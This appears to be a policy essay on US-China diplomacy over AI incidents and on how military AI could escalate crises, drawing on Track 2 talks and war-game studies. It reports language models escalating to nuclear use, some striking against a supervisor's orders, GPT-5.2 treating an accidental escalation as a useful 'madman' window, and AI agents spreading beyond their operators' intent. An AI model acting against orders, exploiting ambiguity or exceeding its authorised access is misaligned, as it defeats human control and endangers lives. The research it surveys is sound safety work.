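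The September wording does not exclude military systems, since a military drone that attacks the wrong ship could fairly count as an "AI incident". But the two presidents dealt with military crisis communications in a separate memorandum, as ABC News reported, and finance officials negotiated the AI channel. In practice, the channel probably covers civilian models first, and military systems only if someone decides to use it for them.

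Experts had asked for more. Ruhl wanted a line for both civilian and military AI, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military might want to tell the PLA that the drone's behavior is unintended. In a proposal published shortly before the September summit, Jiang called for a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worried that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

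The boundary between commercial and military AI incidents is hard to draw because armed forces use commercial models. If a cyber unit runs an American company's model and the model acts outside its instructions, the incident involves both the company's model and a military operation. The unit's commanders would have strong reasons to keep quiet, since a full explanation would reveal what the unit was doing.

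Washington and Beijing could adopt a compromise from the nuclear convention, which does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons but allows them to. The five main nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would report them. The two governments could likewise require warnings about civilian AI and make warnings about military AI optional. They would also need to make sure that a civilian warning reached the armed forces. Placing a military duty officer in the office that receives it could be enough.

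### The fear of deception

Some American specialists distrust crisis lines with China altogether. The Washington Times (2020) reported growing fears among foreign policy experts and officials that new lines could become tools of attack or deception. For example, a government could order a cyberattack, blame a runaway AI agent, and gain a few hours while the victim waits for an explanation.

Governments sometimes lie through private channels. In 1962 a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, Georgi Bolshakov, passed on assurances that Moscow was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba, when the missiles were already on their way. Even so, the Kennedy administration agreed to a hotline with Moscow the next year, because the crisis had shown how dangerous slow messages could be.

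An attacker can falsely claim that an attack was an accident with or without a special line, since an ambassador can deliver the same lie. The victim does not have to accept the claim, and can disconnect its networks, put its forces on alert and ask for proof while the other side explains. Requiring the sender to provide addresses, records and a repair method makes lying less useful to an attacker, because a false warning with a working repair would undo part of the attack.

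These safeguards work least well just before a war. A government that has decided to fight will not care much about its reputation for honest warnings, and may give up one port to distract from a larger attack, so neither military should ever treat a warning as an order to stand down. A warning also should not require the victim to reveal which of its systems have failed, since an attacker could use the answer to measure the damage.

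Suspicion discourages warnings even if nobody ever lies. If Beijing expects tricks, a warning has little effect (q1 stays close to q0), and an honest American official concludes that sending one is not worth the embarrassment. Officials who want the line to be useful in an emergency therefore need to start using it for small, checkable accidents, when neither side would gain much by lying.

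## Official, semi-official and unofficial dialogue compared

People outside government often get to a subject first, because they can raise it before their government has a position. American and Chinese experts were meeting to discuss military AI in 2019, more than four years before officials held their talks in Geneva. Christian Ruhl proposed a US-China hotline for AI incidents in 2024, two years before Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel. It is harder to tell whether governments later act because of these unofficial efforts, and the people who run unofficial talks and raise money for them have a reason to say that governments do.

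### Where the terms come from

In 1981 Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, and William Davidson, a psychiatrist, used the name "track two diplomacy" in the magazine *Foreign Policy* for unofficial contact between adversaries. Official diplomacy was track one. Their definition, which Montville quotes in *Track Two Diplomacy*, described track two as open-minded, "strategically optimistic" and based on the assumption that people can ease a conflict by appealing to each other's goodwill and good sense. By 1987 Montville had a more practical version, in which unofficial talks help leaders by exploring possible solutions in private, without formal bargaining, and never replace official relations.

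Track Two diplomacy began before it had that name. In the early 1960s John Burton, a scholar who had been a senior Australian diplomat, began bringing people from opposing sides together to look for the causes of their conflict. He left out serving officials because he expected them to defend their governments' positions, according to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*.

Later scholars found that hardly any definition fits all the meetings people call Track 2. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Jones (2015) reviews attempts to define the practice. A description of a typical meeting doesn't work as a definition because no two meetings are alike. Defining Track 2 by its participants is difficult because they range from people with no government ties to serving officials "acting in their private capacity". Some writers treat it as a stage before negotiation, but unofficial talks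 can also run alongside official ones or try to replace them.

Jones also regrets the word "diplomacy", since only people who represent a state are diplomats. Christiansen (2019), who studied two long-running series of unofficial talks, concluded that what participants do in them still has a diplomatic purpose. Both can be right, because Jones is writing about authority and Christiansen about purpose. For AI, authority is the more useful test, because a retired general may want the same agreement as a serving one but can't be ordered to carry it out.

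### The three tracks side by side

| | Track 1 | Track 1.5 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Officials, sometimes with expert advisers | Private experts, and officials in a personal capacity | Scholars, retired officials and officers, company staff |
| Whose authority they carry | Their government's | Their own, though the other side may suspect more | Their own, or sometimes their employer's |
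| What they can promise | Whatever their instructions allow | To report back and argue for an idea | To publish, do research or brief officials; company staff may commit their company |
| Deniability | Little | Good, as long as nobody names the officials | Nearly complete |
| Technical depth | Depends on the delegation, and secrecy limits what it can say | High if the right experts come, and officials can correct mistakes about policy | Often high, but weak on secret military systems |
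| When relations break down | Governments often suspend it | Officials may stay away while the experts go on | Usually continues, if people can still travel |

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official, counts deniability, a government's ability to disown what somebody said, among the chief attractions of unofficial talks. It lets experts look for overlap between two governments' policies while leaving both governments able to walk away from the result. The drawback is that nobody can rely on an idea that a government can disown.

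Governments do use that freedom. George Shultz, US Secretary of State from 1982 to 1989, more than once told his staff to inform a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with some unofficial initiative. He writes in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that he worried such efforts would confuse others about the American position. After leaving office and joining some of the talks, he changed his mind and came to think that unofficial meetings can take up subjects that officials cannot approach.

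AI talks between research institutions have been more continuous than those between governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Xiao Qian's centre at Tsinghua University held their ninth round in February 2024 and had completed 14 by June 2026. The US and Chinese governments met on AI once over the same period.

### Hard cases

A serving official who attends a meeting "in a personal capacity" still knows what her ministry thinks and will probably write it a report afterwards. The meeting is Track 1.5 because she cannot commit the ministry to anything. If her minister had sent her to deliver an offer, it would be Track 1, regardless of what the invitation said.

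Participants cannot always tell whether a dialogue is official, semi-official or unofficial. In December 1967, Soviet officials attended a meeting of an unofficial Soviet-American study group on disarmament. One of the Soviet participants in the Pugwash Conferences, the best-known unofficial talks of the Cold War, was a KGB agent. The Americans could reasonably assume that Moscow would hear what they said, and some of them wanted their views to reach Moscow.

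Talks with a Chinese scholar at a state university are Track 2 because he is not an official. The state pays his salary, as American states pay some professors, but the political differences matter more. He usually needs permission to travel to such a meeting and has more to lose than an American scholar by contradicting his country's leaders. He may also have better access to them. The South China Morning Post reported that the Tsinghua team's first leader was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and that her American counterpart was John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings. Neither could commit a government, but both had government contacts.

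American participants have a legal reason to keep the distinction clear. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for a citizen to deal with a foreign government without authorization in order to influence it in a dispute with the United States. Prosecutors have brought charges under it only twice, in 1803 and 1852, and never won a conviction, so the risk for a professor discussing AI safety is tiny.

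The most difficult participant to include is a company engineer who knows an unreleased model. She is not an official, so talks with her count as Track 2, but she may understand the danger better than anyone in either government. If her employer agrees, she can also make promises that a scholar cannot, such as a safety test before release. But she could reveal valuable information just by describing how the model broke into a test network. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. MacCarthy and Schonander reported a month later that the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. An engineer who works on such a model needs her company's lawyers to agree beforehand on what she may discuss.

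### How an idea reaches a government

Occasionally, unofficial talks turn into official ones. A Norwegian scholar started the contacts between Israelis and Palestinians that led to the Oslo Accords of 1993, and governments took over before the signing. More often, ideas from unofficial talks reach officials less directly.

One route is a shared vocabulary. The five main nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of discussion, and Xiao Qian says their example encouraged the Brookings and Tsinghua teams to try the same for AI. The teams wrote parallel glossaries, which Brookings describes as one American list and one Chinese list, so that each side could see what the other meant. They didn't try to agree on common definitions. The glossaries are useful because if an American official proposes "human oversight" of a weapon and a Chinese official accepts,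 they need to know whether they both mean that a person approves each shot.

Unofficial dialogue can also provide officials with drafts. Edelman says officials seldom have time to write a long study of every problem and rely on outsiders for some of that work. For example, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) sets out recommendations to both governments from American and Chinese experts on the digital economy. Participants can also brief officials in person, which is one reason organisers invite former officials.

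Finally, participants may take office themselves. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer, attended a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. Henry Kissinger belonged to the Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control at about the same time, and as Richard Nixon's national security adviser he later helped negotiate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. People also move the other way. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official until 2023 and then led the American team in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. When a former official and his old department agree, it can therefore be hard to tell which influenced the other.

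### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. Scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries met there to discuss nuclear weapons, when American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to do so. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Its admirers credit it above all with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The limit was lowered to one site in 1974, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

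Many Soviet scientists at first thought it odd to ban a defence. The American scientists gave two arguments for the ban. If one country builds a missile shield, the other can overwhelm it by building more missiles, which is cheaper, so the arms race speeds up. In a crisis, a shield also gives each side a reason to attack first, because the shield would then have to stop only the other side's weakened reply.

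According to the usual story, the Americans convinced Soviet scientists of this, the scientists convinced their leaders, and the leaders agreed to a treaty. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* checks each of these claims, relying mostly on research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista.

There is good evidence that the scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Two of those Americans saw him both before and after. Two decades later, a group of Soviet scientists recalled the same change in a letter to their American colleagues, though they dated it to the late 1960s. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes the letter.

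What the scientists told their leaders is much less certain. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* says two senior physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, helped persuade the Soviet government. Men of their rank could certainly reach the leadership, but there are very few records of what they said. The leaders may also have had other reasons to sign. They wanted an agreement with Washington, and they may have concluded that missile defences did not work, in which case they lost almost nothing by giving them up. Rani thinks it about as likely that the leaders would have accepted limits anyway as that the scientists' arguments were crucial.

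At the Glassboro summit in New Jersey in June 1967, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued against missile defence directly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who angrily rejected the argument. A year later Moscow agreed to talks that would cover missile defence. Kosygin may have needed to hear the argument from Soviet scientists, who could present it as good for the Soviet Union. The change is equally consistent with Soviet engineers having lost faith in their system in the meantime.

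Some historians are more confident. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, credits the Americans in Pugwash, and in a smaller group led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, with radically changing Moscow's position. Millionshchikov claimed even more in a 1972 memorandum he drafted for the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which Evangelista found in an archive. It lists six agreements that he believed grew out of Pugwash proposals, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. But Millionshchikov was a leading figure in Pugwash and was reporting on its achievements over 15 years, so he had strong reason to judge its influence generously.

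Unofficial talks seem to have changed the views of important Soviet scientists, who probably made it easier for their leaders to sign a treaty those leaders already found attractive. Kraft (2018) distinguishes influencing a policy from influencing the climate of opinion in which governments make it. She thinks Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy. People study Pugwash because it looks like a success, so it shows what unofficial talks can achieve at their best but little about what they usually achieve.

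The lesson may not apply to China. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, points out that Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders and asks whether Chinese scientists do. He also notes that contacts between Americans and Chinese are much more common than Soviet-American contacts were, so a meeting of arms control scientists is less special. That difference in contact may be shrinking. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, says Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to talk directly.

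### The dialogues on AI

The Brookings-Tsinghua talks have the longest record. They grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, after which Brookings asked Fu Ying whether the two institutions could discuss AI and national security. The first round followed in October. The teams met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic, with money from two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo. Participants described their methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event:

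- For the first few years the teams published nothing, so that people could speak freely.
- Before the early rounds each side wrote down how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the talks, considered these papers among the most useful. If each side believes that the other does not understand the dangers, each has a reason to skip safety work and rush.
- Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios about accidents with AI-enabled weapons. She left out which country had caused the accident, and at some meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same team.
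- Sometimes the Chinese team chose the scenarios and sometimes the American team did. Schneider found the difference informative in itself, because it showed what each side feared most.

The dialogue has produced modest results, including three reports on terminology (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*) and essays by members of both delegations, such as Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In February 2024 the teams discussed their first six terms, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Brookings published the first glossary that August.

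The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more public and less military. Their participants are mostly computer scientists, including Andrew Yao and two other Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers list four meetings in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and each produced a statement:

| Meeting | Main demands |
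|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Governments should require registration of powerful models, and leading developers should spend a third of their research budget on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | States should prepare together for AI emergencies and pay for research on checking each other's safety claims |
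| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that their systems are safe before deployment, and countries should agree on red lines that others can verify |

*Topics for Track IIs*, a guide by the American policy institute IAPS to what such meetings can safely discuss, says that some people from companies also signed the Beijing statement. Their signatures matter more than those of professors because companies can act on the text. But the signatories could not hold each other to it, and leading laboratories now use AI agents to help build their next models. How far this respects the red line on self-improvement depends on how much approval humans still give at each step.

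Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents IDAIS as an heir to Pugwash. In both, famous scientists from rival countries warn about a technology they helped create. But nuclear weapons belonged to governments, which could stop building them, while private companies develop most advanced AI and compete with each other as well as with foreign rivals.

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met privately in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm that works mostly in the Middle East, hosted the meetings. The governments knew about them, and the *Financial Times* revealed them in January 2024. The meetings produced no joint text, so outsiders can judge them only by what participants chose to tell reporters.

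Unofficial talks continued through 2025 and 2026. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, held the eighth round of their digital economy dialogue in Beijing in the last week of October 2025, as Trump and Xi met in Busan. Former officials, scholars and business people discussed chips, AI and mobile networks, and how the two governments could talk more about them. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also convenes unofficial (Track 2) talks, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

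Mixed meetings with a wider membership have also become common. AI Safety Connect brings policymakers, companies and academics together twice a year, alongside AI summits and the UN General Assembly, and met in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Because it is a large public forum, it is useful for spreading ideas but much less useful for admitting mistakes. True Track 1.5 talks on AI between Americans and Chinese are hard to find in the public record, perhaps because the officials who attend prefer to keep them private.

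### Did unofficial talks prepare the Lima statement?

People close to the Brookings-Tsinghua talks link them to the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima in November 2024. At the Brookings event two months later, Kahl said that the teams had agreed on this point and were "proud to say" the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire behind the Minderoo Foundation, went further, telling the audience that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

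On 5 April 2024, seven months before Biden and Xi met in Lima, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the American and Chinese teams shared an understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. China first said so officially in Lima, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). At least by their American partners' account, then, Chinese experts had accepted the principle before Beijing did in public. They are unlikely to have let Brookings publish this if they expected trouble at home.

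The dates do not show that the experts caused the agreement. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts that in November 2023 Biden's aides said Sullivan would keep discussing AI in nuclear command with Wang Yi. Sullivan later wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so officials were working on it months before the Brookings article. The teams may have agreed among themselves much earlier, but neither institution has published a date. Forrest's version is the weakest, since the glossary was two separate lists and Brookings published it only in August 2024, long after the official talks had begun.

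Official policy may also have shaped the unofficial talks. Washington had adopted the principle in 2022, when Kahl was head of policy at the Pentagon, so in the unofficial talks he was defending a position his government already held. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the Lima announcement, since each had its own reasons for the policy.

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes the obstacles as political. Beijing distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington meant openly disagreeing with Moscow. A glossary does not remove political obstacles like these. Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but does not credit them with the statement.

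The experts plausibly helped. They could show American officials that well-connected people in Beijing found the principle acceptable, and they may have helped their Chinese colleagues explain it at home. Only the Chinese side could confirm that their help mattered. In the Soviet case, historians waited decades for a document like Millionshchikov's memorandum, and even that came from an interested party.

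### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious weakness of Track 2 meetings is that nobody in them can order a ministry to answer the phone. Sullivan writes that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". Kyle Chan, a Brookings scholar, adds a reason particular to China. Officials and companies there need a "green light from the top" before they engage seriously, he said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), and only official talks supply it. Defenders of Track 2 mostly accept this, but argue that official talks go better when somebody has done the preparation. Ryan Hass, who worked on China at the White House under Obama and now helps to lead the Brookings talks, called the official Geneva meeting of 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of what it was for.

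Critics also complain that the same few people keep taking part. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams were deliberately stable, and Xiao estimated that the pool of Chinese experts around them numbered 20 to 30. A small circle can start to mistake its own agreement for agreement between two countries. But trust takes repeated meetings, and the Pugwash experience favours small groups. Kubbig found that the big Pugwash conferences needed a smaller and more effective offshoot. It is better to add members gradually, as Tsinghua did when Dong Ting joined its terminology group in 2023. Engineers who build the systems would be the most useful additions.

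There is some truth in a related complaint that Chinese participants repeat the official line. When a journalist asked the Brookings panel in 2025 how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, there was a silence, and then only Schneider answered. She said that nobody there could speak for either military and that Washington had published its policies but the Chinese side had not yet done so. Yet at the same event Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly any mental task), and Xiao told the audience that other Chinese scientists strongly disagreed with him.

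Participants speak more freely about technical questions than about what the PLA does, so organisers are unlikely to learn much about Chinese weapons. Imaginary scenarios help because participants can say what "Country A" should do without criticising a real country. Even when participants only repeat the official position, changes in it from one year to the next can be informative.

Leaking know-how is a more serious risk with AI than it was with many earlier subjects. A paper on how AI systems fail, like the ones the two teams exchanged, may help a rival build systems that fail less often. That can benefit both sides if it prevents an accidental attack, but it can hurt one side if it makes the other's missiles more accurate. Private experts also have no government office checking their remarks in advance. Chan suggests starting the official talks with incidents that are already public,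 which gives people real cases to discuss without revealing anything new, and this would suit unofficial talks too. Anthropic's chief executive was stricter in 2026, when he refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

Participants also face risks. Xiao wants meetings where researchers can disagree openly without fearing that attendance will hurt their employers or make later travel harder. If such risks keep the most careful people away, the talks will lose some of the most needed participants.

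Most officials probably ignore most of what Track 2 produces. Part of the reason is the lack of time that Edelman mentions, and Jones describes a long professional prejudice against outsiders. Supporters such as Rani answer that a few great successes may justify many failures, just as one good investment can pay for several bad ones. That is reasonable up to a point, but it could justify any amount of talk, because a great success always remains possible. Funders can ask which officials will read the result and what decision those officials have to make soon. Pugwash seems to have mattered when Soviet leaders already wanted an agreement and needed reasons for a particular one.

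### What each track can do

Some work needs all three kinds of dialogue, such as writing the missing definition of an AI incident. Unofficial experts could draft the list of critical systems and test it against the accidents of 2026. They can include company engineers, admit that their own country's models have failed, and keep working if the two governments stop talking. Officials find all of this difficult because whatever they admit becomes their government's position.

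A Track 1.5 meeting could then show the draft to the officials who would have to use it. A duty officer might notice that she could not confirm an intrusion within the proposed time, or that a term has another meaning in her ministry. She can say so without committing anyone, and the Chinese side can see her reaction. Scholars meeting on their own would have to guess how she would react, and in formal talks she would probably need clearance before speaking.

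Only Track 1 can turn the draft into an obligation, assign staff to the channel and order the armed forces to listen to it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests a similar sequence for nuclear policy. He would like Washington and Beijing to extend the Lima principle to other strategic weapons, and he thinks unofficial talks could begin to work out which ones. The two presidents would still have to agree to any extension.

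## How military AI could escalate a crisis

AI could make a crisis worse by hurrying the officers who make the decisions, giving them bad advice, or doing something that the other side takes for a deliberate attack. Most such risks do not require a machine to decide on war, so a rule that a human must approve each use of force, like the one Bessent described in November, leaves much of the danger in place. There is no well-known case of AI turning a crisis between nuclear powers into a war, so the evidence comes from older accidents, war games and experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

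### Less time to decide

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He took six days to announce a response. Several of his advisers at first wanted to bomb the missile sites, and Kennedy leaned that way too, but by the end of the week he had settled on a naval blockade.

AI could deprive leaders of such a week to deliberate. If one side's software can find and assign targets in minutes, the other side has to worry about losing its ships or missiles while its leaders are still talking. That gives it a reason to shorten its deliberations or let some weapons fire without waiting for approval. If its rival notices and does the same, a mistake could lead to a strike hours before a staff officer would have caught it.

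Targeting has already become much faster. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), before 2026, 20 people in an American army corps used the Maven targeting system to match the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the Iran war, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by the American research institute RAND, examined the effect of speed in a war game. Players could decide how much freedom to give their autonomous systems, and they used these settings to show resolve. The systems' speed then led to escalation that nobody had intended. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The study was exploratory, so it shows that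 speed can cause unintended escalation but not how often it would.

### Acts that nobody ordered

Engineers call an algorithm brittle if it works well in familiar conditions but fails badly in others. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) cites brittleness among the risks that could lead to an unintended conflict between the United States and China. For example, an uncrewed American patrol boat might learn to recognise attack craft from recordings made in calm weather. In a storm near Taiwan, it could then mistake a Chinese fishing boat for an attack craft and open fire. A Chinese coastguard ship might fire back, and an American destroyer might come to recover the patrol boat. Breaking Defense reports that existing maritime rules fit uncrewed vessels poorly, because some require lookouts and others cover only vessels with crews.

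The other side may also be unable to tell a malfunction from an order. If the Chinese commander assumes the Americans ordered the boat to fire, he will prepare for another attack. The Americans will then see his preparations and may think he is about to strike.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders of two rival powers. To simulate accidental escalation, the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made the move. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. The rival had no way to know that the move was an accident, and the side responsible did not always want to clear it up. After one of its accidents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote that the event "provides a 'madman' window", since the rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

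*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested how human experts would respond to a similar accident. In its war game, 214 people with national security backgrounds formed 48 teams and advised the American president during a standoff near Taiwan between a carrier group and boats of China's maritime militia. Whatever the teams recommended, the president then used a new AI weapon, which misfired and caused casualties among the militia. Teams had read different accounts of the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but this made no significant difference to their advice on using it. Their response to the misfire did depend on whether China seemed to want to escalate. That is sensible, but it makes a government's reaction to an accident depend on its guess about the rival's intentions, and a malfunction makes those intentions harder to guess.

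### Attacks on shared networks

Armed forces often use the same satellites and communication links for conventional and nuclear operations. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect launches of both conventional and nuclear missiles. An AI agent that breaks into such a network to blunt a conventional attack might also disable part of the nuclear warning system, either because it spreads further than its operators expected or because they didn't know the network also carried nuclear warnings. The victim then has to consider that someone may be blinding it before a nuclear strike. It may move its missiles out of their bases or shorten the procedure for launching them, and the attacker may interpret these steps as preparations to fire.

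Few governments would admit to such an intrusion, so there is little public evidence. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by CSIS, another Washington think tank, predicts that armed forces will target each other's networks more selectively as they rely more on AI. It warns against blinding a rival that might have a "dead hand", a system like the one the Soviet Union built to launch its missiles even if an attack had killed its leaders.

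Better intelligence software could have a similar effect without any intrusion. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND feared AI analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming easier to find and destroy. China keeps many of its missiles on mobile launchers so that an enemy cannot find them all. If Chinese commanders thought American software could find them all, they would have a reason to fire early in a war rather than lose the missiles, even if they were wrong about the software.

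### Forged messages and video

In November 2008, while gunmen were attacking Mumbai, someone telephoned Pakistan's president, claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice called the real foreign minister, who said he had not made the call.

The hoaxer needed only a telephone. AI makes the same trick easier and more convincing, and it can fake a person's face as well as their voice. A third party that wanted to start a war, or just cause trouble, could release a fake video of an admiral ordering an attack. If the other side moved its forces in response to the fake order, the admiral's own country would have to react to a real movement.

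Leaders can often expose a forgery quickly. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms, and he released a real one the same day. Forgeries aimed at software are harder to expose. Experts told RAND that an enemy could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. An AI adviser might recommend a strike based on a false radar track or a doctored satellite image that no human had looked at.

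### Advice that officers trust too much

A decision-support system can make a crisis worse if it recommends force too often or if officers accept its advice too readily. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine "automation bias." Suppose a program wrongly reports that a Chinese missile unit is preparing to fire. An American officer with an hour to decide would ask for another satellite picture, but an officer with five minutes and a program that has been right all week might recommend a strike.

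Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had been to university. Everyone looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed human analyst or AI system, and could change their answers. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was described as a human or an AI.

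Military training may help to explain this, according to the study. But the cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice round, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are fairly sure of an answer have less reason to change it. The experiment suggests that officers won't necessarily believe whatever appears on a screen, but it doesn't show how they would behave days into a real crisis.

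### Language models in simulated conflicts

Much of the evidence that software might favour force comes from tests of language models. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models. In each simulation, a single model played all eight countries in an invented world. The simulations lasted 14 turns and began either in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. Each turn, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes.

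All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

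These results do not show whether people would have done better. To find out, Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices of three OpenAI models with those of experts in their Taiwan scenario. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the more capable GPT-4o matched them on only 9. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and the two more capable models were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the models simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed with each other far too easily. A commander who used such a model in place of a staff would therefore miss the debate that a staff is meant to provide.

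Payne's study had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games. Companies have since replaced these models with stronger ones. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
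|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (smaller, for the battlefield) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (on the enemy's homeland) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because one of the program's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Rivals backed down in response to nuclear threats and attacks only 25% of the time.

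GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in crisis games without a deadline and every time in games with one. A tester who ran only games without a deadline would have thought the model cautious.

But a less aggressive AI adviser is not always safer, because caution can also lead to war. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan war game in which a human team playing China faced an AI-run American side that signalled it wanted to avoid a confrontation. The Chinese side attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu as a step towards invasion. When it faced a human-run American side that seemed readier to fight, it backed down. The people playing China were Americans, so the result is weak evidence of how Beijing would act.

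### Why the results differ

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a much larger study, reports less alarming results. It collected 380,560 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In questions about a crisis, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

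Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is arithmetic, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. The two sides in Payne's games made about 31 choices between them on average. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time and its choices were independent, at least one such choice would occur in

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

of the games. To reach 95%, the rate per choice would have to be about 9%. Choices within a game are not really independent, since one nuclear strike tends to bring another, so this is only a rough comparison. Payne's models do seem to have been readier to use nuclear weapons, but not nearly fifty times readier.

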